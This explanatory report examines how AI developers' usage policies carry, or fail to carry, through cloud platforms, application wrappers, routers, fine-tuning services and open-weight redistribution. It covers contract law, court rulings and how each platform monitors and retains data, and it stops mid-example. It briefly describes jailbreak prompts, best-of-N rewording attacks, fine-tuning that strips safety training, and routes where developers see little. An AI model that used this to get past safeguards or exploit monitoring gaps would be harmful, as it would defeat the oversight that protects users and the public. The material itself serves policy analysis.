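# Whether AI usage policies survive resellers, application wrappers, fine-tuning platforms and open-weight redistribution

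## Usage policies and the routes from developer to end user

A usage policy is a binding list of purposes for which people may not use an AI model, or may use it only under certain conditions. The developer, the company that trained the model, writes the policy. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have one. Many developers call it an "acceptable use policy". Typical entries are fraud, malware and harassment, and a customer who breaks the rules can lose access to the model.

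Developers deal directly with only some of the people who use their models. A hospital may get Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and a student may use a GPT model inside a note-taking program. The hospital and the student are end users, the people or organisations that finally use the model. Amazon and the maker of the note-taking program are intermediaries, which pass on access to the model or its outputs from the developer to the end user. How much force the developer's rules have over end users depends on who signed which contract and whose computers run the model.

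### What the policies contain

OpenAI and Anthropic both put new versions of their usage policies into force in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, biometrics or communications, even if the tracking only involves analysis of data collected earlier. It also sets conditions on some uses that it allows. A lender that uses Claude to recommend whether to approve a loan must have a qualified person review the recommendation, with the authority to change it, and must tell the applicant that AI was involved.

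These rules differ considerably in how a breach can be detected. A request for a bomb design appears in the text that the user types, but no text that reaches the model shows whether anyone at the bank actually reviewed the loan recommendation.

A usage policy is a private rule, and much of what it forbids is legal. OpenAI, for example, bars political campaigning, which is legal in almost every country that holds elections. The usual penalty for a violation is loss of access, and OpenAI warns customers that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". Governments have mostly let companies decide what their policies contain. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but does not require them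 to enforce those policies. China goes further by requiring providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law.

Model cards and software licences resemble usage policies. A model card is a description published alongside a model, and it often lists uses the developer considers out of scope. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts. Microsoft's card for its small model Phi-2 listed production use without prior evaluation as out of scope, but Microsoft released the model under the MIT licence, which has no use restrictions, so a company that ignored the card broke no rule. A software licence permits people to copy and run a program when copyright would otherwise forbid it. It can include a usage policy, as with Meta's Llama models. When users access a model on a server without receiving a copy, the developer puts the policy in its terms of service instead.

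The policy also differs from how the model behaves. Developers train their models to refuse many forbidden requests, and Klyman calls the rules for this a model behavior policy. The two kinds of policy overlap only loosely; for instance, developers train models to be polite without forbidding anyone to ask for rudeness.

### The first survey

Klyman's paper was also the first systematic description of these policies. Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and recorded every forbidden use, treating two as the same only if their wording was nearly identical. This produced 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, had 6. Disinformation appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, child sexual abuse or other harm to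 children in 21, and weapons in 7. Klyman took the gap between the first two as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability.

The counts measure how explicit a policy is, which is not quite the same as how strict it is. All 30 developers forbade illegal content, so even the shortest list ruled out a great deal. Developers that publish their models for download had slightly longer lists on average (24.5 restrictions, against 20 for the others). Klyman suggests several reasons: many of them reuse standard licences, the sample left out the many such developers with no policy, and a ban places little burden on a developer that has no means of enforcing it.

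Differences between developers' policies are a practical problem for an intermediary that carries many models. For each pair of policies, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 categories that both developers prohibited or both left out. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60% of the categories. Amazon could therefore build separate enforcement for each model or apply the strictest version of every rule to all of them. Klyman found little evidence that intermediaries had built tools to enforce developers' policies.

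The survey is old for this field, but the variation has lasted. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five large developers in November 2025 and found a weapons category in those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in those of Google, DeepSeek or xAI.

### Six routes to the end user

It matters who holds the account and who operates the computers, because the account holder agreed to the developer's terms and the computers' operator can filter requests and keep records.

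Cloud platforms rent out computing power and also offer AI models. Amazon Bedrock, for example, includes Claude. Bedrock customers have an account with Amazon but not with Anthropic, and the model runs on Amazon's servers. Anthropic still counts these customers as users under its policy, as Cornelißen (2026) notes specifically for Bedrock in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*.

An application wrapper is a product whose features run on another company's model. The product reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The note-taking program Notion, for example, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Notion holds the account with the model's developer, its users have accounts only with Notion, and the model runs on the developer's servers or a cloud platform's. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) distinguish the customer from the "Customer's End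 Users". A developer can ask the customer to send an end-user identifier with each request, a code that distinguishes users without revealing who they are. Until November 2022, OpenAI required customers to register their applications.

Routers, also known as gateways, sell direct access to many developers' models through one account. Customers of OpenRouter, a well-known router, normally pay OpenRouter, which holds the accounts with the suppliers and forwards each request to servers belonging to the developer or a hosting company. A router's customers can send the model anything, whereas an application such as a note-taking program narrows what people are likely to ask. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies that give third parties direct access to its models to get approval first, but it exempts applications that only use a model to power their features. A relay does the same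 job as a router but without permission, forwarding customers' requests through accounts it holds. Anthropic explicitly forbids this, including when the requests go through consumer subscriptions.

A contractor supplies the model as one part of a larger system that it builds or runs for a client, often a government. In November 2024 the data-analysis company Palantir announced that it would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies inside its own platform, on Amazon's servers. The agency's staff use the model, while the contractor holds the account and arranges access. The published policy may not be the one that applies on this route, because Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers where it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants exceptions case by case.

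Hosted fine-tuning is further training of a model on a customer's own data, on a provider's servers. Together AI sells this service for models that other companies have published. The customer has an account with Together, which trains the model and can then run it on its own machines. The original developer need not be involved. Some developers also offer fine-tuning of their own models, in which case they manage the customer's account and the servers themselves. Fine-tuning can still remove a model's safety training under this arrangement. Klyman cites experiments in which fine-tuning through an API did so, making the model more likely to violate its developer's policy.

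When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, people can use the model without going through a provider. They can download Meta's Llama, for example, and run it on their own or rented computers without an account with Meta. People also fine-tune, merge or compress these models and share the resulting derivatives. Klyman counted more than 3,000 models using the Llama 2 licence in 2024 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It is doubtful how much such a licence achieves, partly because courts may not treat model weights as protected by copyright.

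In practice the routes combine. A router may buy access to Claude from Amazon and sell it to a small application, which puts three companies between Anthropic and the end user. The usual contractual solution is a flow-down clause, which requires a customer to impose the same restrictions on its own customers.

### Four tests, and the simplest case

How much of a rule survives a hand-over depends on whether a contract containing it binds the end user, whether a technical measure blocks the forbidden use, whether anyone who cares about the rule can see that use, and whether anyone can punish it. Some of these conditions can hold without the others. For example, a user may be bound by a licence when nobody can observe them, or be stopped by a filter without having agreed to any terms.

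The simplest case has no intermediary: a person opens ChatGPT or Claude.ai, the developer's own chatbot, and types.

That person is bound by the usage policy because it is part of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract between Anthropic and the individual. This arrangement is standard. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study of six generative AI services, describes acceptance of the terms as a condition of access. Davidson and colleagues observe that users tend not to read terms, so few will know what they accepted. The contract gives the developer grounds to act, but it probably does less to change what people type.

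Blocking is partly effective. The model refuses many forbidden requests, and Anthropic adds real-time safeguards that can stop an output, though it says that triggering one does not by itself indicate a violation. Users have found many ways around such measures, from rewording a request to writing elaborate "jailbreak" prompts that override a model's training. No filter could reliably apply some other rules, such as OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty, because a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether or not the student intends to hand it in.

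A developer can see much of what happens on its own chatbot because it runs the servers that process the conversations. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or outputs after serving a request, but ordinary chatbot users do not have this arrangement. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that the company caught state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Developers have a much harder time tracking what people do with an answer after copying it elsewhere.

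Outsiders see very little even here. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, including how and how often they enforce their usage policies. The average score across all topics was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and use after release was among the least disclosed areas. According to Klyman, Google had earlier told the index's researchers that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

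The developer controls the account, so it can punish violations directly. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or ban them. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording of the policy and reports that Anthropic used to reserve these steps for cases where it learned of a violation, whereas suspicion is now enough. OpenAI lets users appeal. Both companies report child sexual abuse material to outside authorities, which can lead to consequences well beyond a lost account. For most other breaches a ban is the main sanction, and someone who can open a new account under another name may lose little by it. Anthropic forbids this too, but can enforce the rule only if it recognises the person.

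## How contracts carry a usage policy down the chain

Someone who uses an OpenAI model inside another company's product usually has a contract only with that company. Under the legal principle of privity, a contract binds only the parties who made it. If OpenAI and a software company agree that nobody will use a model for gambling, that agreement does not bind the software company's customers, and OpenAI cannot sue them for breach of contract if they use the model for gambling.

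A contract binds only the parties who agree to it, whereas a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work, including strangers. As Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Their article examines whether courts would enforce AI companies' terms at all. Even if they would, a usage policy binds an end user at the far end of a chain only if each contract along the way repeats the policy or refers to it.

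### Getting the rule into the next contract

The simplest approach is to write a policy that covers everybody. Anthropic's applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services", explicitly including customers who get Claude through "cloud providers and authorized resellers" and "the end users of products or ...".

A scope clause like this defines what Anthropic considers a violation, but it probably does not bind an end user who never saw it. US courts generally require reasonable notice of the terms and some sign of agreement. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Under that decision, terms that a site merely posts are unenforceable, terms that the user has to click to accept are enforceable, and a notice beside a sign-in button falls in between. Users of a note-taking app see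 the app's terms and may not know that it runs on Claude. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not to name the model. The scope clause probably matters most for Anthropic's direct customers, who cannot easily argue that the policy covers only their own staff.

OpenAI relies more on promises from its customers. Under the May 2025 version of the Services Agreement, its contract for businesses, each customer promises that it "will not, and will not permit End Users to" use the service in a way that violates the law or OpenAI's policies. End users include anyone who uses an application the customer built on the API. The customer is also "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account".

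That wording leaves the method to the customer, which might copy the rule into its own terms, filter requests, or do nothing. OpenAI requires more for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from text descriptions. Customers may not use it to reproduce a real person's voice without consent, and they "must require End Users to comply with these requirements". This is a flow-down clause in the strict sense, because the customer has to pass on the rule itself. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lets customers offer its service to their own users "only in accordance with this Agreement". The same contract expressly disclaims privity with those users by denying any "direct contractual relationship between xAI and the End-Users".

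Companies can also incorporate a policy by reference, which means the contract makes another document part of the agreement by naming it. OpenAI's agreement incorporates OpenAI's own policies this way, while Amazon also incorporates those of other companies. According to *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Amazon requires Bedrock customers to follow the policy of whichever developer made the model they use, in addition to Amazon's own. A Bedrock customer that uses Claude has therefore promised Amazon that it will follow Anthropic's policy.

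A contract that incorporates a usage policy can bind customers to later versions or keep them under an earlier one. ConductAtlas reads Amazon's terms as automatically binding customers to any change a developer makes. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers with a signed order mostly stayed under the policies in force when they signed or last renewed. A company that signed a one-year order in June 2025 would therefore have kept the old usage policy when OpenAI rewrote it that October. If the agreement's documents conflicted, the order form took priority and the usage policy came last, so a negotiated order form could loosen a published rule without any outsider knowing. Klyman found it unclear how far developers' private contracts with cloud platforms and other partners change the developers' published policies.

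An intermediary might instead replace the developer's policy with its own code of conduct. Its customers would then have agreed only to the intermediary's version, which could be looser or stricter, and only the contract between the developer and the intermediary would show whether the developer had accepted the change. Some intermediaries avoid this by copying the developer's terms. Databricks, a data-platform company, hosts the 2025 text of OpenAI's usage policy. Carahsoft, which resells software to US government agencies, includes OpenAI's customer agreement in its contract file. Copying keeps the developer's wording, but someone has to replace the copy when the original changes.

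### Four parties and one forbidden use

OpenAI's usage policy forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons". Suppose a cloud platform offers an OpenAI model, a software vendor uses that model to build a program that summarises phone calls, and a company buys the program for its call centre. A manager there then asks the program to rank the staff each week by how angry or discouraged they sound. The manager wants the ranking for performance reviews, so the medical and safety exception does not apply.

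If the vendor had built on Claude, a broader rule would apply. Anthropic forbids systems that infer any person's emotions, with the same two exceptions, so the vendor also couldn't score the callers' mood, which OpenAI's rule probably allows.

A real cloud platform would negotiate its own contract with OpenAI. This example assumes that both that contract and the platform's contract with the vendor repeat the main terms of the May 2025 agreement. The platform has then promised OpenAI that it will not permit violations, and the vendor has promised the platform the same.

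The employer has promised only what is in the vendor's terms. If the vendor copied the rule on emotions, the employer has broken a promise to the vendor. If the vendor only requires its customers to obey the law, the outcome depends on the country, because the European Union forbids this practice and other places may not. If the vendor's terms don't cover the practice, the employer has broken no promise to anyone, although the vendor has probably broken its own. The vendor might argue that it cannot "permit" something it never knew about, but that defence is weak because the vendor is responsible for all activity under its account.

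| Party | What it promised | Who can sue it for breach | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Promised OpenAI not to permit violations | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Software vendor | Promised the cloud not to permit violations | The cloud | The cloud, or OpenAI if the cloud fails to act |
| Employer | Whatever the vendor's terms contain | The vendor, if its terms include the rule | The vendor |

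The workers do not appear in the table because nobody in the chain promised them anything. Courts make an exception to privity when the parties to a contract meant it to benefit an outsider, who can then sue to enforce it. OpenAI's agreement states that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries, so the call-centre staff could not rely on this exception.

The same sentence could work against OpenAI if the cloud provider copies it into its contract with the vendor. OpenAI would not be a party to that contract, so it could not sue under it when the vendor breaks OpenAI's usage policy. A developer that wants the right to sue has to get the intermediary to name the developer as a beneficiary.

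The chain also breaks when an output goes to someone outside it. If the employer passes its ranking to a staffing agency that has no contract with any of the four companies, the agency can use it as it likes. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have sometimes let restrictions on a physical object or a copy of a program bind whoever later acquires it, but that OpenAI attaches no such restriction to the text its models produce. OpenAI assigns its customers whatever rights it has in that text.

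Companies lower in the chain can end up paying for a misuse even where the rule does not bind the final user. Under the agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim over a use that broke the rules, or over the customer's application. If one of the workers sued OpenAI, the cloud would have to pay, and it could then try to recover the money from the vendor. This gives each company some reason to monitor the next one, but only if it thinks somebody will sue. Terms that move risk onto customers have critics. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* warns that one-sided AI terms can shield the companies that write them from liability. It summarises Newman and Sawicki's working paper *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), which proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising the cumulative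 use of unenforceable ones.

### Why developers suspend accounts instead of suing

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms of use. The only enforcement they found was account suspension. They point to open image generators such as Stable Diffusion as an obvious test case. The licences for these models prohibit harassment, and many people have used the models to make sexual images of others without consent, yet the developers have not sued them. San Francisco's City Attorney sued companies that ran websites for making such images, but under California's law on unfair business practices, which does not depend on the licences.

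OpenAI's agreement allows it to limit or suspend a customer that violates its policies, without proving loss and, if necessary, without prior notice. A claim for damages takes much longer than suspension, because the parties have to spend up to sixty days trying to settle before either can start arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial. OpenAI can go straight to court only in certain cases, such as when it seeks an order to stop abuse of its service.

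The possible award is also small. The agreement limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the preceding twelve months, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and a few other cases. A software company that spent $5,000 on the API in that period would normally owe no more than $5,000 for breaking the usage policy. The later January 2026 version, covered in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, still has both the arbitration requirement and the twelve-month limit. OpenAI would also have trouble showing that it lost anything when a call-centre manager ranked the staff by mood.

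Henderson and Lemley also suggest a strategic reason. Developers train their models on text they collect from websites, sometimes in breach of the websites' terms, and many face lawsuits over it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce terms of use strictly might help the people suing it, and losing would weaken its own terms.

The longer the chain, the harder it is for OpenAI to suspend only the customer that broke the policy. OpenAI can ask the cloud to suspend the vendor, or do it directly if the cloud doesn't act promptly. But then all the vendor's customers would lose the program, including those that only wanted summaries of their calls. In this example, only the vendor can easily cut off the one employer, and it would lose a paying customer by doing so. Suspending the cloud would affect even more people who did nothing wrong, so OpenAI would presumably threaten it only in extreme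 cases.

### Whether courts would enforce the terms

This assumes that a usage policy is enforceable at least between the companies that agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that many AI terms are enforceable even there, and their argument begins with copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in a model, people do not need a licence to copy it, and the conditions in a copyright licence have no force of their own.

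Henderson and Lemley think developers probably own no copyright in model weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers, and US copyright law requires a human author. It also excludes purely functional material such as procedures. Courts do protect machine code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which no human can read either. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it is a translation of a text that programmers wrote, and no such text exists for weights. The software that runs a model probably does qualify for copyright, but users can usually swap it for another program.

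Without copyright, developers must rely on contract law, which is state law. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state laws that create equivalent rights. A court may therefore refuse to enforce a contract that would give a company control over copying that Congress chose not to give it.

US courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, reasoned that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright because it requires agreement. Many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit in New York went the other way in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was claiming a right that belongs to copyright law. In 2024 Judge Alsup, of the federal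 trial court for northern California, rejected claims by the social media company X against Bright Data, which had collected public posts and sold them. He wrote that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users.

The Ninth Circuit's position matters for AI companies because OpenAI's agreement sends most customers' court disputes to San Francisco. A 2017 survey by the law professor Guy Rub counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that follow *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley think the court may have changed its position since then.

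The preemption argument has a fairly good answer, much of which Henderson and Lemley set out themselves. Most rules in usage policies concern what people do with a model and have little to do with copying. A ban on impersonation protects privacy, for example, and a ban on malware protects computer security. Courts may well treat such rules as different in kind from copyright. Henderson and Lemley consider these rules safer from preemption than bans on using outputs to train competing models, although they warn that Alsup's reasoning could extend to these rules too. The preemption argument is weak against the rule on workers' emotions, because the manager in the example copied nothing that OpenAI could claim to own.

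Contracts at the top of the chain are also more likely to hold up because they are between companies with lawyers. Alsup said his decision was not about "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which describes a negotiated deal between OpenAI and a cloud platform quite well. His reasoning is a bigger threat to mass-market terms and to licences attached to downloadable weights. Someone who has downloaded a model no longer needs the developer, but a customer of a hosted model needs the provider to keep answering requests. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can generally refuse access to its own service, whether or not its other terms are enforceable.

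A more recent ruling favours enforcement. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for collecting posts to train Claude, alleging breach of contract among other things. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* explains that Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson, who sits on the same court as Alsup, disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. Anthropic was thus arguing for a broad reading of preemption that would make its own terms harder to enforce, the awkward position Henderson and Lemley had described. The ruling supports usage policies only modestly, because it was about scraping and decided which court would hear the case.

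Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to succeed in using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, against people outside their contracts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the statute merely by misusing access they lawfully have, and tricking a model into answering a forbidden question seems to them to be misuse of that sort. The Ninth Circuit has since read the statute narrowly in an AI case. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the court lifted an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity from letting its browser assistant shop on Amazon for users. The court held that Perplexity, acting through the assistant, does not "access" Amazon's computers. The dispute did not involve a usage policy,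 but the ruling gives developers no encouragement to use the statute against people who never agreed to their terms.

### What the law adds to the contracts

Legislators have begun to require companies to pass on usage policies in some cases. Under the disclosure duty that Klyman describes in the EU's AI Act, OpenAI would have to tell the call-centre vendor about its usage policy, because the vendor builds the model into its own product. The duty does not cover the employer, which only buys a finished program. It also does not require the vendor to pass the policy on, so an EU vendor could know OpenAI's rule and leave it out of its own terms.

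California requires a flow-down clause, but for only one rule. Henderson and Lemley explain that under the state's AI Transparency Act, developers must build their systems to add hidden markers that identify content as AI-generated. A developer that licenses its system to another company must contractually require the licensee to keep this capability. If the developer learns that the licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

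A law can also forbid the use itself, as the AI Act does with inferring workers' emotions. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists this among the Act's prohibited practices, in nearly the same words as OpenAI's usage policy. An EU employer that ranks its staff by mood is breaking the law, whatever the vendor's terms. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach and argue that statutes, not companies' terms, should separate acceptable uses of AI from harmful ones. This approach does not help with rules that go beyond the law, such as OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. If the call centre used the same program to write campaign scripts, the vendor's terms would again determine whether it had broken a promise.

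## What the developer can block and see when someone else holds the customer

A promise in a contract has little effect if nobody notices when a customer breaks it. Whether anyone would notice the call-centre manager ranking staff by mood depends mostly on who runs the servers and who keeps the records.

Developers build some safeguards into a model and others around it. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so any company that runs an unmodified copy gets the refusals too. The other safeguards are separate software and staff. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes those in ChatGPT. Automated tools, including classifiers that score text for signs of a particular harm, scan conversations, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI can close the account, ban the same person's other accounts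 and try to stop them from opening new ones.

To do this, a company needs the text of the request, a record of earlier requests and control over the account. A cloud platform that runs the model on its own servers has all of these, and the developer may have none. Claude should refuse to help build a bomb on Amazon Bedrock just as it does on Claude.ai. But Anthropic cannot read the request on Bedrock, check what else the customer asked that week or close the customer's Amazon account. If the customer has fine-tuned the model to stop refusing, only the platform's safeguards remain.

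Refusals work worst against misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. The model may treat each version as new. A monitoring system can easily spot the repetition, but only if the prompts were stored. On its own API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, but use through a cloud provider often leaves fewer records.

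### How the cloud platforms monitor

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that runs Bedrock, looks for breaches of its own rules and of the developers' policies. Until recently it did so without storing prompts or outputs or having a person review them, according to the April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It could send developers anonymised classifier metrics, which might show that some Bedrock traffic looked harmful but not who had sent it.

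AWS still stores nothing for many models, including Claude Opus 4.8. When a classifier flags traffic to OpenAI's models, apart from a few with open weights, AWS now keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. For Claude Fable, the strongest series Anthropic offers to the general public, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI receives any of this text. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock rejects Fable requests from customers who haven't switched on human review. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the account holder to ask about it and can suspend access.

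Microsoft sells models through Foundry, and what the developer can see there depends on which developer it is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and tells customers that OpenAI has no access to their prompts or outputs. Microsoft filters requests in real time and looks for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. When it finds one, another AI model usually reviews a sample of the text, and authorised Microsoft employees read it if necessary. Microsoft's current privacy page doesn't say how long it keeps text for these employees. Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that an earlier version of the page gave a limit of thirty days, which Microsoft had since removed.

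Claude works differently on the same service. Customers pay Microsoft, but Anthropic operates the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can run some Claude models on Microsoft's machines, while Fable runs only on Anthropic's. In both cases, Anthropic reviews content flagged by its safety systems and keeps classifier scores and identifiers on its own systems. Anthropic can therefore monitor a Foundry customer much as it would a direct one.

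Google's rules depend on the model and the customer's contract. For most of its own Gemini models, Google Cloud may log prompts when a classifier detects something suspicious, and it stores them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google classifies the strongest models from other developers, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "Advanced AI". It logs every prompt and response for these models and stores them for up to 30 days. Newer Opus and Sonnet models also count as Advanced AI when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens some safeguards for approved security work, so Google logs that use in full too.

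Google and Anthropic contradict each other about who gets these logs. Google says customers must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic says in its article on retention that the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's page may be out of date, because Amazon dropped a similar rule. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs to use Fable 5. AWS no longer supports such sharing.

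| Model and platform | Who runs detection | Text stored by default | Who may read it | Does the developer get prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS | None | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Nobody; the analysis is automated | No |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | No |
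| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft | Text selected for human review, no stated period | Microsoft staff | No |
| Claude Fable on Foundry | Anthropic | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic staff, if flagged | Yes |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google, with tools from the developer | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | The companies disagree |

OpenAI and AWS may store and review suspected images of child sexual abuse even where they keep nothing else.

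The platforms also differ in which rules they monitor for breaches of. AWS checks for breaches of the developers' usage policies. Microsoft checks for breaches of its own code of conduct and "other applicable product terms", so it may not check for breaches of a rule that only OpenAI has. Customers can adjust the sensitivity of Microsoft's real-time filters, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch them off.

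Google has a stronger contract for sales through resellers. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* generally requires a reseller to put equivalent obligations into its customer contracts and name Google as a third-party beneficiary. It does not require the reseller to name Anthropic or OpenAI, so they would still have to rely on Google to act.

### Stricter retention for the strongest models

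Anthropic began requiring data retention in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these two and four later versions, the newest from November. Anthropic requires at least 30 days of retention for all six on every platform where it offers them. Customers with zero data retention could keep it for older models, but most had to give it up to use the new ones.

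Some customers objected to the data retention requirement, and they had good reasons. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relayed a report by The Verge. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from more than 100 organisations, including large US banks. Many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. If another company stores their data, they have to tell their own customers and change their contracts.

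Retention also affects people who never chose the developer. A patient whose doctor dictates notes into an AI program has no say in whether the transcript stays on a server for a month. Almost all the text stored under such a rule comes from people who have done nothing wrong. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic prevents its staff from reading retained conversations by default, lets only a small group of approved reviewers open flagged ones, and records every access in a tamper-proof log. Customers still have to trust Anthropic to follow these rules, and some cannot legally accept such an arrangement however well Anthropic runs it.

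In August, OpenAI presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the system automatically compares related requests while the text stays on servers the customer controls. If it finds signs of misuse, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. The customer can see the full alert and decide whether to share the text, for instance to appeal a suspension.

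In September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the logs for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. The alerts go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers therefore need their own staff to investigate them.

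This probably works well when a bank's employee breaks the rules or a criminal takes over the bank's account, because the bank wants to stop them too. It works less well if the customer itself is breaking the rules, since the alert then goes to the violator. Anthropic can still act on other evidence, and it says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic". OpenAI at least receives a signal it can use to suspend the customer, but it cannot read the text to check whether the alert is correct.

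Both systems also concentrate on severe risks. Nothing in either announcement suggests that they would look for a call-centre manager using a model to infer emotions, or a company using one to write campaign leaflets. Longer retention makes catching a hacker more likely, but it may do very little to enforce the ordinary rules in a usage policy.

### Who can get less monitoring

The companies mostly offer reduced monitoring to customers they know. Microsoft accepts applications for this only from customers that work with one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Once it approves a customer, Microsoft stops storing that customer's text for human review, although automated checks can continue. Microsoft warned in its 2025 documentation that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers.

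The developer sometimes has a say in whether a customer gets zero data retention, even where it cannot see prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google forwards requests for zero retention on OpenAI's flagship models to OpenAI, which decides whether to grant them. A customer that already has OpenAI's approval for the direct API must apply again. AWS likewise consults the developer before granting zero retention for a model that normally requires storage. Until 31 December 2026, AWS is offering zero retention for Fable to customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

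Knowing the customer is less reassuring when the customer is an intermediary, because a reputable software company may have thousands of users that neither it nor the developer has checked. OpenAI makes customers with reduced monitoring responsible for their users' compliance, but those customers then have to do the monitoring that OpenAI has given up. Anthropic is more careful and limits its temporary zero-retention offer for Fable to customers' internal business applications, although makers of some products can extend it to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic.

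### Many users behind one key

Suppose a software company builds a writing assistant on a developer's API and 100,000 people use it. The assistant sends all their requests with the same API key, which identifies the company's account. Of these people, 200 use the assistant for something the developer forbids. The developer has a detector that flags 90% of violators and 0.1% of everyone else.

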